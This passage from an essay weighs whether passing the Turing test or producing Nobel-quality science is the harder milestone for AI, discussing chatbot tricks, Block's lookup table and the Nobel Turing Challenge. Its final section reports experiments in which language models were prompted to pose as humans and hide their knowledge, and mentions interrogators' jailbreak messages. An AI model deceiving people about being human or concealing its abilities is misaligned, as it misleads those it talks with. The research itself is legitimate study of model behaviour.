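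A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that Turney's program fails on even simple questions of this kind. It attributes this to the program's inability to understand how words relate to one another and to their context, and adds that a clever interrogator would identify the machine even if it could answer many such questions. This is a good objection to counting neighbouring words, but it does not show that the associations are missing from the text, because a better learning method might still extract them. A large language model takes account of word order and context, which Turney's program mostly ignored.

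### What would decide the question

Jones and Bergen reported that language models without bodies have since passed five-minute three-party tests, but the interrogators had no polled ratings to compare the answers with, so French's claim needs a harder test. That test should not reuse his own examples, because he published them in 1990 along with his explanation of why "Flugly" suits a teddy bear, and a model's training text may include both.

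Researchers would have to invent new words and comparisons after the model's training data ends, then poll a large sample of people from one culture about them. They would put the same questions to the model and to people outside the sample, and see whether an interrogator who had the poll results could pick out the model. The interrogator should be suspicious of answers too close to the average as well as those too far from it. Many of the questions should be about smell, touch and balance, where a body ought to matter most.

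If interrogators did no better than chance at identifying the machine over a hundred such questions, French would be wrong. He argued that only something that had lived as a human could pass, so one machine without a body would be enough to refute him. If the machine failed, the result would be harder to interpret. If its errors were spread across all subjects and shrank as developers trained models on more text, the cause would probably be the training. French would have a much stronger case if the errors were mostly about bodily experience and did not shrink with more text.

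People born without a particular sense would make a useful comparison. In one of his later questions, French asks for a rating of the smell of a wet bath towel. If people born without a sense of smell rate it much as everyone else does, they must have learned to do so from what others say and write, and a machine could too.

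## The argument that conversation can be mastered by shortcuts

The argument from shortcuts implies that the Turing test is the easier milestone, because a machine could pass with less intelligence than the test is supposed to reveal. The arguments from concealment and human quirks imply the opposite. The shortcut argument starts from the AGI-09 expert's remark that better language processing might get a program through a third-grade exam without a third-grader's intelligence.

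Suppose an exam asks how many apples Tom has left after giving five of his twelve to Ann. A child has to understand what happened and then subtract. A program could pick out the two numbers, detect the word "left" and subtract the smaller from the larger, without understanding what an apple is or what giving involves. This is a language shortcut, a way to do well on a test conducted in words without the ability the test is meant to measure.

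Conversation leaves more room for shortcuts than an exam does, because an exam question usually has one right answer, whereas a remark has many acceptable replies, including a joke, a change of subject or another question. A program can therefore respond acceptably to a question without answering it, even though the interrogator can ask anything.

For the Turing test to come first, shortcuts must be good enough for conversation, and there must be nothing comparable for Nobel-quality science.

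### Judges who see a mind too readily

Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT published Eliza in 1966. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a version about 200 lines long. The program searched each message for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, "father" outranked "everybody", so Eliza used a stock reply about fathers. It could also swap "me" and "you" to turn a statement into a question, and it saved sentences containing "my" to bring up later when it found no keyword.

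Eliza played a psychotherapist, who can reasonably answer a question with a question, so the program needed very little knowledge. Christian (2011), in *Mind vs. Machine*, reports that people asked to be left alone with it, sometimes for hours. In 1966 an article in a psychiatric journal suggested that such a system could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was horrified and became one of AI's best-known opponents.

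But these people were not trying to find out whether they were talking to a machine. Block notes that Eliza rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities. Its success is good evidence that people see understanding where there is none, but only weak evidence that such a program could pass a test with a suspicious interrogator.

Even so, people can go on talking to a program they have reason to suspect. In 1989 a Dublin undergraduate, Mark Humphrys, put an Eliza-style program online that insulted people instead of counselling them. Christian recounts that a user in Iowa argued with it for almost an hour and a half, and at one point complained that it sounded like a robot that repeats everything. People in a quarrel respond only to the last insult, so a program can keep up without remembering the conversation. Richard Wallace, whose chatbot ALICE won the Loebner competition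 three times, thought most casual conversation worked the same way.

The argument in Iowa lasted longer than the hour the AGI-09 surveyors had in mind, so a longer test helps only if the interrogator asks questions that depend on what came earlier.

### Characters with an excuse

A program can also pose as someone whose failures seem natural. The Loebner competition rewarded this from its start in 1991. Its organisers knew that no program could yet pass an unrestricted test, so they gave each witness a single topic and told the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". They recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special expertise in computer science.

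Five of the ten judges classed Joseph Weintraub's program, PC Therapist, as human. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994), who was a referee at the event, attributes this result to the program's choice of topic, "whimsical conversation". The topic was really a style, and it made nonsense acceptable. Judges could excuse an ignored question or a garbled sentence as whimsy, and still take an occasional apt reply as a sign of a person.

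Afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have detected his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which was also forbidden.

The five votes also overstate the program's success. Equipment failures had left only two human witnesses, and the judges knew there were at least two, so a judge who mistook one of the humans for a machine had to call a machine human to reach two. On average, the judges still ranked both humans above all six programs.

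The best-known program of this kind is Eugene Goostman, which three programmers began developing in St Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, so judges could attribute its poor English to the boy's nationality and its ignorance to his age. In five-minute conversations, it convinced 29% of judges at Bletchley Park in 2012 and 33% of 30 judges at the Royal Society in 2014 that it was human. Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2014 event, declared that the program had passed the Turing test.

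That claim relied on treating the 30% in Turing's forecast as a pass mark. The judges in 2014 talked to a human at the same time as the program, and two-thirds of them were not fooled. The program's answers were very weak. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it couldn't choose right now. It said a camel had somewhere between two and four legs, and gave the same answer for an ant. The character's age of 13 doesn't excuse these answers. The character fooled only judges who did not ask such questions, or who took the replies for teenage cheek.

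The test becomes worthless if a program may play a character as unresponsive as its programmer likes. After psychiatrists failed to distinguish the program PARRY from patients with paranoia, Weizenbaum published a parody, which Shieber quotes, describing a model of a patient who never responds. The model could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

### Learning the patterns of text

Eliza and Goostman dodged questions because their programmers had to write the replies by hand and could not foresee most of what people would say. A large language model needs to dodge much less often because it can adapt what it learned in training to a new remark. Its training text contains thousands of problems like the one about Tom's apples, along with quarrels, condolences and complaints about the weather.

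*Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay, argues that memorisation is another shortcut. It points out that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, the American test for new lawyers, although it lacked the memory, sustained reasoning and factual reliability that legal practice requires. The essay attributes the pass to memorising a vast amount of training material. It is right that GPT-4 could pass the exam without being able to practise law, but its explanation is probably too simple, because a model that had only memorised answers would fail on questions worded in a new way.

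An interrogator can test whether a machine has learned a superficial pattern or the ability itself by changing a familiar question so that the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. Suppose Tom has twelve apples, promises five to Ann and then forgets to give them to her. A child will see that he still has twelve, but a program that simply subtracts will answer seven. One correct answer proves little, since the machine may have been trained on that question. But if it correctly answers hundreds of new ones on many subjects, it starts to look as if the machine has learned the ability itself.

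### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined the most extreme shortcut, a machine that looks up everything it says. Its programmers list every remark an interrogator could open with and write one sensible reply to each. They then list everything the interrogator could type after each reply, write replies to those, and continue until they have covered an hour of conversation. During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply.

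The machine would pass, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability at chess from it.

The table of replies grows exponentially with the number of turns. If the interrogator can choose among *m* remarks at each turn, the programmers need *m* replies for the first turn, *m*² for the second and *m*ⁿ for the *n*th. Block put the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences at 10¹⁵, which he admitted was an arbitrary guess. The table below uses both his figure and a far smaller one, a choice of only 1,000 remarks at each turn.

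| Turn | Replies needed with 1,000 possible remarks | Replies needed with 10¹⁵ possible remarks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10³ | 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁷⁵ |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 50 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

Ten turns might fill five minutes. With Block's figure, the table would need more replies by the sixth turn than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). Even with only 1,000 possible remarks per turn, programmers who wrote a billion replies a second would take about 30 trillion years to prepare for ten turns.

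Block's guess was also low. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limited the interrogator to 500 characters a turn, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common English words. He still counted about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at a single turn.

In 2007, Shieber estimated how long a conversation could be before a table of all possible conversations became too large for the universe to store. An English word carries about five bits of information, so each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 2⁵, or 32. He assumed the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, a generous figure. A table that size could cover conversations of up to about 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech.

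In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) later lowered the limit on how long a memorizing machine could converse to between 18 and 37 seconds, depending on the physical assumptions. A more ordinary memory, a ball one mile in radius holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would be enough for 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about 19 words.

By the same arithmetic, a language model made up of a trillion 16-bit numbers would have room for a table covering about nine words, so it is not looking up replies in a table like Block's when it holds a five-minute conversation.

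Block was attacking the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A single logically possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim, so the size of his machine did not trouble him. Shieber agrees that Block is right in principle. McDermott disagrees, because a table might be a converted form of an intelligent program, in which case it would not obviously lack intelligence. But most people who hear Block's argument accept it, and it gives a good reason to care how a machine produces its replies as well as how good they are.

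In practice, we can learn very little from the table about which milestone is easier. Nobody could build it, and it doesn't imply that a small program with a few tricks could do nearly as well. Block thought that a modest table combined with Eliza's methods might match an ordinary, inattentive person. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how. He suspects that people see a simple chatbot survive a short chat and assume that a program ten times as long would survive a chat ten times as long. The table shows why that is wrong, since each extra turn requires a thousand times as many stored replies even when the interrogator has only 1,000 possible remarks.

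The thought experiment does show one difference between the milestones, because Block's programmers could in principle fill a table with conversations, since they already know how to converse, but not with discoveries that nobody has made.

### Why substitute tests turn out to be easy

Researchers often use a test as a substitute for an ability that is hard to measure. *Toward Better AI Milestones* observes that the substitute tends to be easier for machines than the ability itself. Chess was once treated as a test of reasoning, until programs mastered it by searching through possible moves, without being able to reason about anything else. The essay treats the Turing test as another such substitute, for human thinking in general.

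Shieber explained how a competition can make this worse. He imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest flight under human power. The first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the head of the prize committee announces that flight has made little progress. Shieber thought the Loebner competition similarly rewarded evasions and fake typing errors, while research that might one day produce real conversation did not improve a contestant's chances that year. He saw the same tendency in US government contests for programs that extract information from text, where entrants were turning from analyzing language to spotting keywords.

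In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong applied a general principle, often called Goodhart's law, to the Turing test. It holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He imagined a school inspector who is impressed by pupils' answers about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, then learns that the school has taught nothing else for three years because it knew what the inspector would ask. Armstrong expected that the first machines to pass the Turing test would be built for that purpose. They might talk fluently but lack other abilities, so that any plan they gave would sound good and then fail. He would have been much more impressed by a machine that passed despite being designed to track rats across a city.

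His prediction was only partly right. GPT-4.5, which passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute test, was a general-purpose model rather than one built for the test. But it was trained to predict human text, which is close to what passing the test requires, so its success is weaker evidence of other abilities than it would be for a machine trained on something unrelated.

A machine that produces Nobel-quality science has done what people wanted, rather than a substitute for it. For this reason, *Toward Better AI Milestones* includes new theorems and scientific discoveries among its preferred milestones. However, it excludes flukes and the results of specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because science has shortcuts too. A narrow program may solve an important problem without being able to do anything else.

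This weakens the claim that the Turing test must come first, since that claim assumes science has no shortcuts. A specialised program might reach the science milestone early if one important result is enough, though not under the broader standard of the Nobel Turing Challenge.

### How a stricter test closes off the tricks

Defenders of the Turing test reply that these tricks worked only because the tests were weak. Computer experts watching the 1991 contest could easily tell the programs from the people. An interrogator who knows how chatbots work will refer back to something said ten minutes earlier, repeat a question, or ask one that needs common sense rather than information.

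Narrow preparation also tends to show when the conversation moves beyond the prepared topic. Christian describes a program called Catherine that held a judge's interest in 1997 by talking about the Clintons and the Whitewater scandal. When the judge said goodbye and asked whether Catherine needed water before the next round, the program answered with unrelated stock phrases.

Direct comparison with a human makes the tricks even harder to use, because seeming plausible is no longer enough. If an interrogator scores witnesses out of ten for humanness and accepts anyone who gets at least six, a program that always scores seven will pass every two-party test, but it will lose every three-party test against people who score eight.

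A program's score depends partly on its human rivals, who have to make an effort to seem human. At the 2008 Loebner contest, judges chose a program over a human five times, and Christian found from the transcripts that some of the humans had been dull and guarded. He spent months preparing to be a human witness the following year, and talked as much as he could. In one five-minute conversation he typed 1,089 keystrokes, against 356 from the program Cleverbot. No judge chose a program over a human that year. The 2009 contest had only four judges, and the previous year's best program did not enter, so preparation may not explain all of the change.

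These measures work well against programs like Eliza and Goostman, which cannot follow a conversation or answer a simple question about a camel. They are less certain to work against a language model, which can usually do both. If expert interrogators questioned such a model for hours and still could not tell it from a person, they would need evidence from outside the conversation to call its success a shortcut. Armstrong's example suggests that they could get this evidence by asking the machine for a plan, carrying it out and seeing whether it works.

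## The argument that great science demands more than conversation

Even if nobody could pass the Turing test by shortcuts, Nobel-quality science might still be the harder milestone. The most obvious reason is the surveyors' comparison with human development. Most children can hold a conversation by the age of four, whereas well under a thousand people have won a Nobel Prize in science since 1901. AI Impacts quotes the surveyors as writing only that "one might think" the science would take longer, but this expectation probably explains why their experts' answers surprised them.

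How rare an ability is among people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for machines. Nearly everyone can hold a conversation because evolution shaped human brains for it and children practise for years. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but a cheap computer does it instantly. Great discoveries are rare partly for reasons unrelated to how hard the thinking is, since a scientist also needs training, money, equipment and some luck, and has to get there before anyone else. Nobel Prizes are rarer still because at most three people can share one, and that limit would be the same if there were ten times as many brilliant chemists.

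A better version of the argument has to name abilities that great science requires and conversation doesn't.

### What a discovery takes

*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of AI systems that do research on their own, proposes a "Nobel-Turing Test". To pass, a machine would have to find an important gap in existing knowledge, think of a hypothesis that isn't obvious, design a new kind of experiment to test it, and recognise which results mattered. An interrogator in an ordinary Turing test can't expect any of this, because most people couldn't do it either.

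Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the hard part of great science is choosing the question. He compares this to inventing the game of Go, which he considers harder than mastering the game. He calls current models "yes-men on servers", too agreeable to challenge accepted assumptions (Fortune, 2025). Ross King, who built the first robot scientist, says in AIhub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026) that AI often beats people at generating ideas within a narrow area, but is "not close" to directing research.

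This is a weakness, but many prizewinning discoveries answered questions that scientists already considered important. Biologists could see the value of turning adult cells back into stem cells long before Shinya Yamanaka managed it in 2006. A machine that solved this problem after people posed it would have done Nobel-quality work, though without the autonomy that the Nobel Turing Challenge requires.

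Other critics doubt that AI can form an idea that existing knowledge doesn't already contain. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule and induction finds a rule to fit many cases, whereas abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling. In the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path and guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune. Mercury was straying too, but when they made the same guess there, they found no planet. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, general relativity.

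Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction. Einstein couldn't have deduced its axioms either, because they were the premises from which he deduced everything else. Zahavy concludes that large language models are "structurally incapable" of such a leap, although he thinks models that can simulate the physical world consistently might help overcome this limit.

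In February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested testing this by training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it rediscovers general relativity. Zhang (2026) describes two similar attempts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Michael Hla trained a model on material from before 1900. Its output once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but mostly imitated the language of old physics texts. Nick Levine and his colleagues built a model whose training text was supposed to stop at 1930, yet it correctly answered some questions about the 1950s, presumably because later material had slipped in.

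Neither attempt settles much. A model limited to old texts has far less to learn from than a modern one, so it may fail for lack of material. If it succeeded, the result would be suspect because of leaks like the one in Levine's model. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues avoided both problems by training a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model did not find the law of gravity they shared, and produced a different wrong law for each system. That is a clear failure to generalise, but the model was built for orbital mechanics, and a general-purpose one might do better.

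There is also evidence that AI can produce new ideas. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews recent results and concludes that they refute the strongest claims that AI only recombines what it has read. According to Zhang, even Mullainathan sees a real conceptual advance in AI's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though he adds that the proof drew on ideas already in the literature. Huxiu's *AI for Science爆发* (2026) reports a more sceptical view from Cao Yuan, formerly of DeepMind, who says that AI cannot abstract new concepts such as "number" or "force", and that no computer may be able to. The second claim implies that human brains do something no computer could simulate, and there is no good evidence for that.

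These critics also tend to use Einstein as the standard, which is higher than Nobel-quality science requires. Most Nobel Prizes reward work less sweeping than a new theory of space and time, and Einstein's own prize was mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.

A new idea still has to hold up when tested against the physical world. King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that AI systems choose their experiments from a set that people have defined. His first robot scientist, Adam, could choose among experiments on how yeast grows, but could not have invented a different kind of measurement. Great advances have often depended on new tools, such as the telescope or DNA sequencing. When an experiment went wrong, a machine would also have to work out whether the hypothesis or the equipment was at fault.

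Finally, someone has to notice that a result matters. A researcher in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory once used far too much of a chemical by mistake and produced a thin film. Shirakawa saw that the film was interesting, and it led to plastics that conduct electricity and to a share of the 2000 chemistry prize. A machine set to optimise the original reaction might have recorded the run as a failure. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Collins thinks this kind of judgement belongs to communities of scientists, who have to agree on what counts as data and find words for what they did not foresee.

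There is some evidence that AI judges importance poorly. Jedlička notes that Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers, often judged its own ideas to be new when they weren't. In *HybridQuestion* (2026), AI agents largely agreed with human experts about the top ten scientific breakthroughs of 2025, but differed from them about the ten biggest questions for 2026. The disagreement is harder to interpret, since nobody yet knows whether the experts or the agents chose better. The agents may also have agreed with the experts about 2025 partly because people had already written about those breakthroughs.

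### Why science may suit machines better

A machine could have all these weaknesses and still do Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, because science is easier in other ways. King observes that "nature is honest". An experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but nature doesn't try to trick the scientist the way an interrogator tries to trick the machine. The machine also doesn't need to pass as human, since a result can be correct even if it obviously came from a computer.

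King adds that a scientific problem has a limited scope. A machine studying yeast can ignore politics and vegetables, but an interrogator may ask about either. He told AIhub, though, that he does not know whether a machine that was a genius at physics but knew nothing of poetry or history would be enough. When his interviewer doubted that it would be, King replied that people once thought chess needed such broad knowledge too.

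Perhaps the biggest difference between the two milestones is how much failure is allowed. An interrogator sees every reply, and one bad reply can expose the machine, whereas a scientist can discard any number of bad ideas and publish the good one. Suppose only one in 10,000 of a machine's ideas is right. If it produces 30,000 of them, and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The machine then has to find the right one, so it matters that scientific answers can be checked.

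Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, proposes that machines generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, whether or not they look important, and expects that some will lead to major discoveries. Human scientists usually pursue the hypotheses that seem most likely to be important. Kitano argues that his approach would also make discoveries that people miss because the steps leading to them look unpromising. He answers the objection that asking the right question matters more than brute force by arguing that AI researchers once thought brute force hopeless for chess, and that Deep Blue and AlphaGo showed otherwise.

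Some prizewinning work looks like a search. Yamanaka began with 24 genes that might turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. They had nearly 17 million (2²⁴) possible combinations, far too many to test. He found that all 24 together worked, then left out one at a time to see which mattered, and eventually reached a set of four. Choosing the 24 candidates took knowledge and judgement, but a machine could have done the rest of the search.

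Kitano accepts that science differs from a game in important ways. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions and exact rules, while the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite and the published data contain many errors. Testing a hypothesis can also require a long and expensive experiment. This last difference weakens his comparison most, because searching through 30,000 ideas is practical only if each test is cheap.

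### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Moravec's paradox is that abstract reasoning has often been easier to automate than everyday human skills. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to perfect vision and movement, so we use these abilities without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it, so it is easier for a machine to outperform us.

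Moravec's paradox seems to favour the experts who expect Nobel-quality science to come first, but it applies only loosely here. Chatting feels effortless, which suggests that it hides a great deal of complexity, while physics feels hard. However, Moravec was thinking mainly of perception and movement, and a typed conversation needs neither. Language also evolved much more recently than vision.

Large language models weaken the comparison further, because they learn everyday conversation from text without anyone writing down its rules. King told AIhub that he had not expected this to work so well. He had assumed that such systems would need a deep internal model of the world, or even a body.

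Moravec's paradox applies much better to laboratory work. King describes robots that transfer liquids automatically while a technician loads plates, opens packages, replaces pipette tips and deals with faults. Kitano cites an analysis of 1,628 papers which found that commercial robots could automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols, but a robot that can run most of a protocol may still need a person for simple tasks such as opening packages. The paradox therefore suggests that theoretical science is easier for machines than people might expect, and experimental science harder.

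### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The Challenge grew out of *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, published four years before the London workshop, in which Kitano (2016) called for an AI system that could make prizeworthy discoveries in biomedical science. His 2021 article set out the full goal, which is for AI to make Nobel-level discoveries autonomously by 2050.

A document from the Cabinet Office of Japan explains this wording. The organisers referred to the Nobel Prize because "AI which makes scientific discoveries" would not convey how important the discoveries had to be. They added "autonomously" to rule out systems that merely analyse data well, and they gave a deadline so that researchers could set milestones.

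Kitano prefers discovery to imitation mainly because human scientists have limits that a machine need not share. They can read only a tiny part of the literature, and they favour hypotheses that already look promising. A machine that faithfully copied them would copy these limits too. He wants a "science of science" that works out how discovery can happen, even if the result looks nothing like human research. Hayes and Ford had made a similar argument about aeroplanes and birds.

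Kitano still considers imitation, asking whether a successful machine would also pass the Feigenbaum test, a variant of the Turing test in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from an expert in some field. He points out that nobody has met Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, and that a developer could similarly invent a scientist with a name, a publication record and an author ID. He would consider the Challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to worry about who or what it was honouring. But he leaves open whether a machine would do science as people do, and it could meet his goal either way.

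Opinions on the 2050 target vary. King thought the chances of meeting it were falling until large language models arrived, and in March 2026 he still doubted that these models would be enough on their own. By August he was writing that "progress is ahead of schedule". In an interview published the same month, Cao expected Nobel-level discoveries by AI alone to take at least another twenty or thirty years.

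### Proof and the laboratory

Much of this disagreement depends on the field. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it with little computation if it is written in a formal language. For a famous conjecture, people have also already chosen the question and agreed that the answer matters. A machine then needs only one of the abilities that critics say AI lacks, which is forming a new idea, and it can try as many ideas as its computing power allows. The argument that great science is harder than conversation is therefore weakest for famous conjectures. It is stronger for opening up new subjects in mathematics, because that requires deciding what is worth defining and proving.

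Computer science and parts of theoretical physics are similar when a calculation or simulation can settle the question. Yin (2024), in *“Turing Tests” For An AI Scientist*, proposes seven tests in which a machine must rediscover a historic result, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion or the equation for a vibrating string, without having read about it. Yin left out chemistry, biology and geology because they need either physical experiments or knowledge from outside a small, controlled set of data. A machine could therefore pass all seven without showing that it could do the kind of work that wins most Nobel Prizes in chemistry and medicine.

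Large-scale search is much less attractive when ideas have to be tested in a laboratory. Suppose three of the machine's 30,000 ideas are right, and an experiment wrongly supports a false idea 5% of the time. Even if experiments never miss a true idea, the first round leaves the three good ideas among about 1,500 bad ones. An independent second round cuts the bad ones to about 75, and a third to about four. At $1,000 an experiment, the three rounds cost more than $31 million, nearly all of it in the first. A machine that could discard most of the bad ideas before testing them would save most of that money, so scientific judgement is worth far more in a laboratory than in a field with cheap proof checking.

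Experiments also take time, however good the idea. Jedlička describes how drug development still depends on toxicity studies, clinical trials and regulatory approval. Better predictions of protein shapes can't replace these steps. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, estimates that it has made structural biology roughly 5–10% more efficient. Such delays affect when a machine reaches the milestone more than how intelligent it has to be. An AGI-09 expert who pictured a new medicine proven in patients would have had good reason to add a decade to the forecast, while one who pictured a theorem could have added almost nothing.

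## What experiments on passing as human have shown

Most arguments about how hard the Turing test is were made when no program could keep up an open conversation for five minutes. Language models have now passed the three-party test in conversations of five and fifteen minutes, so researchers can check some of those arguments against results. The same model could pass or fail depending on a short set of written instructions.

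### The five-minute games

The fullest evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which was first released in March 2025 and published in final form in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Language models had already done well in the two-party form, where interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time when each model played a character. Jones and Bergen expected the three-party form to be harder.

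The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and the machine side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app, and had to choose which was human after at most five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that their speed would not give it away.

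After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so each witness sent only about four replies.

The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and a version of Eliza, the keyword program from the 1960s. They included Eliza as a check on the interrogators, because if interrogators couldn't tell even Eliza from a person, their failure to spot a better program would mean little. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

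| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups | Games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at picking the human. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt met this standard easily in both groups. LLaMa's pass is less secure. It won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, and a simple 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students may really have been better than chance at spotting it. The standard is also easier to meet with fewer games. Even without the persona prompt,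 neither model scored significantly below 50% among Prolific workers, although both clearly failed with the undergraduates.

GPT-4.5's 73% is strange for a different reason, because it is well above the 50% that an indistinguishable machine would score. If everyone who interrogated GPT-4.5 had reversed their verdict, nearly three in four would have been right. So GPT-4.5 differed noticeably from the human witnesses, but in ways that made interrogators think it was the human. It passed partly because interrogators had a mistaken idea of how people write in a five-minute chat with a stranger.

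### What the persona prompt added

Both versions of the prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. Both also included the instructions given to human participants, details of the interface, and news from after the model's training ended. Prompts for models that faced undergraduates listed current psychology courses, and prompts for those that faced Prolific workers included what the study paid.

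The persona prompt added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. With that addition, GPT-4.5's win rate doubled and LLaMa's rose by 18 percentage points.

A model without the persona therefore had its instructions and most of the facts a human witness would have, but it still lost almost two games in three. GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than Eliza in either group, although it was far more capable and could answer questions that Eliza could not parse. This is probably because it kept writing like the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be, while Eliza's short, vague replies did not resemble a modern chatbot's.

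The models also relied on people to find a convincing character for them to play. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt and the two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. This need not have inflated the results, since they then ran new, preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses they had published in advance. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human-like but perhaps lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

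The choice of character probably helped too. Interrogators do not expect a shy young person to write much, use perfect grammar or know a lot. But this character excuses much less than Eugene Goostman's did, because people still expect an introverted young adult to follow the conversation and answer simple questions.

The persona prompt both encouraged the model to hide its knowledge and polish and told it which human habits to adopt. This matters for the dispute between the AGI-09 experts because the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from concealment and how much from imitating those habits. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one prompt that only limited what the model appeared to know and another that only gave it a personality.

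### What interrogators asked about

Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, whereas defenders of the Turing test usually picture an interrogator who probes for weaknesses. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human.

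Questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that these are easy for a language model because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, but few tried either. Those who did may also have been better interrogators in other ways, so the tricks themselves may not explain their success. But Joseph Weintraub had also recommended gibberish for exposing his own Loebner program.

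When interrogators explained their verdicts, 27% of their reasons concerned writing style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many could only say that a witness felt right. Interrogators seldom mentioned knowledge or reasoning.

A witness's ignorance was one of the best clues that it was human. Interrogators who picked a witness as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge or had made an error were right more often than most. One wrote that the witness didn't know something "that any AI should know". This clue would not have helped if the machines had hidden their knowledge perfectly, so the persona prompt must have concealed it only partly. Partial concealment was enough because most interrogators didn't look for the clue.

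The undergraduates identified every machine more often than the Prolific workers did. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, while the Prolific workers relied more on emotional ones, but this does not fully explain the gap, because the undergraduates were more accurate with almost every type of question. The UC San Diego researchers suggest that the undergraduates had more in common with their human witnesses, who knew the same campus. French had assumed that judges and human witnesses would share a culture, and the undergraduates came closer to this than the Prolific workers did.

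Interrogators who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. But these were ordinary participants reporting their own knowledge and use, so the result is a poor guide to how well a specialist would do.

### Does a longer conversation help?

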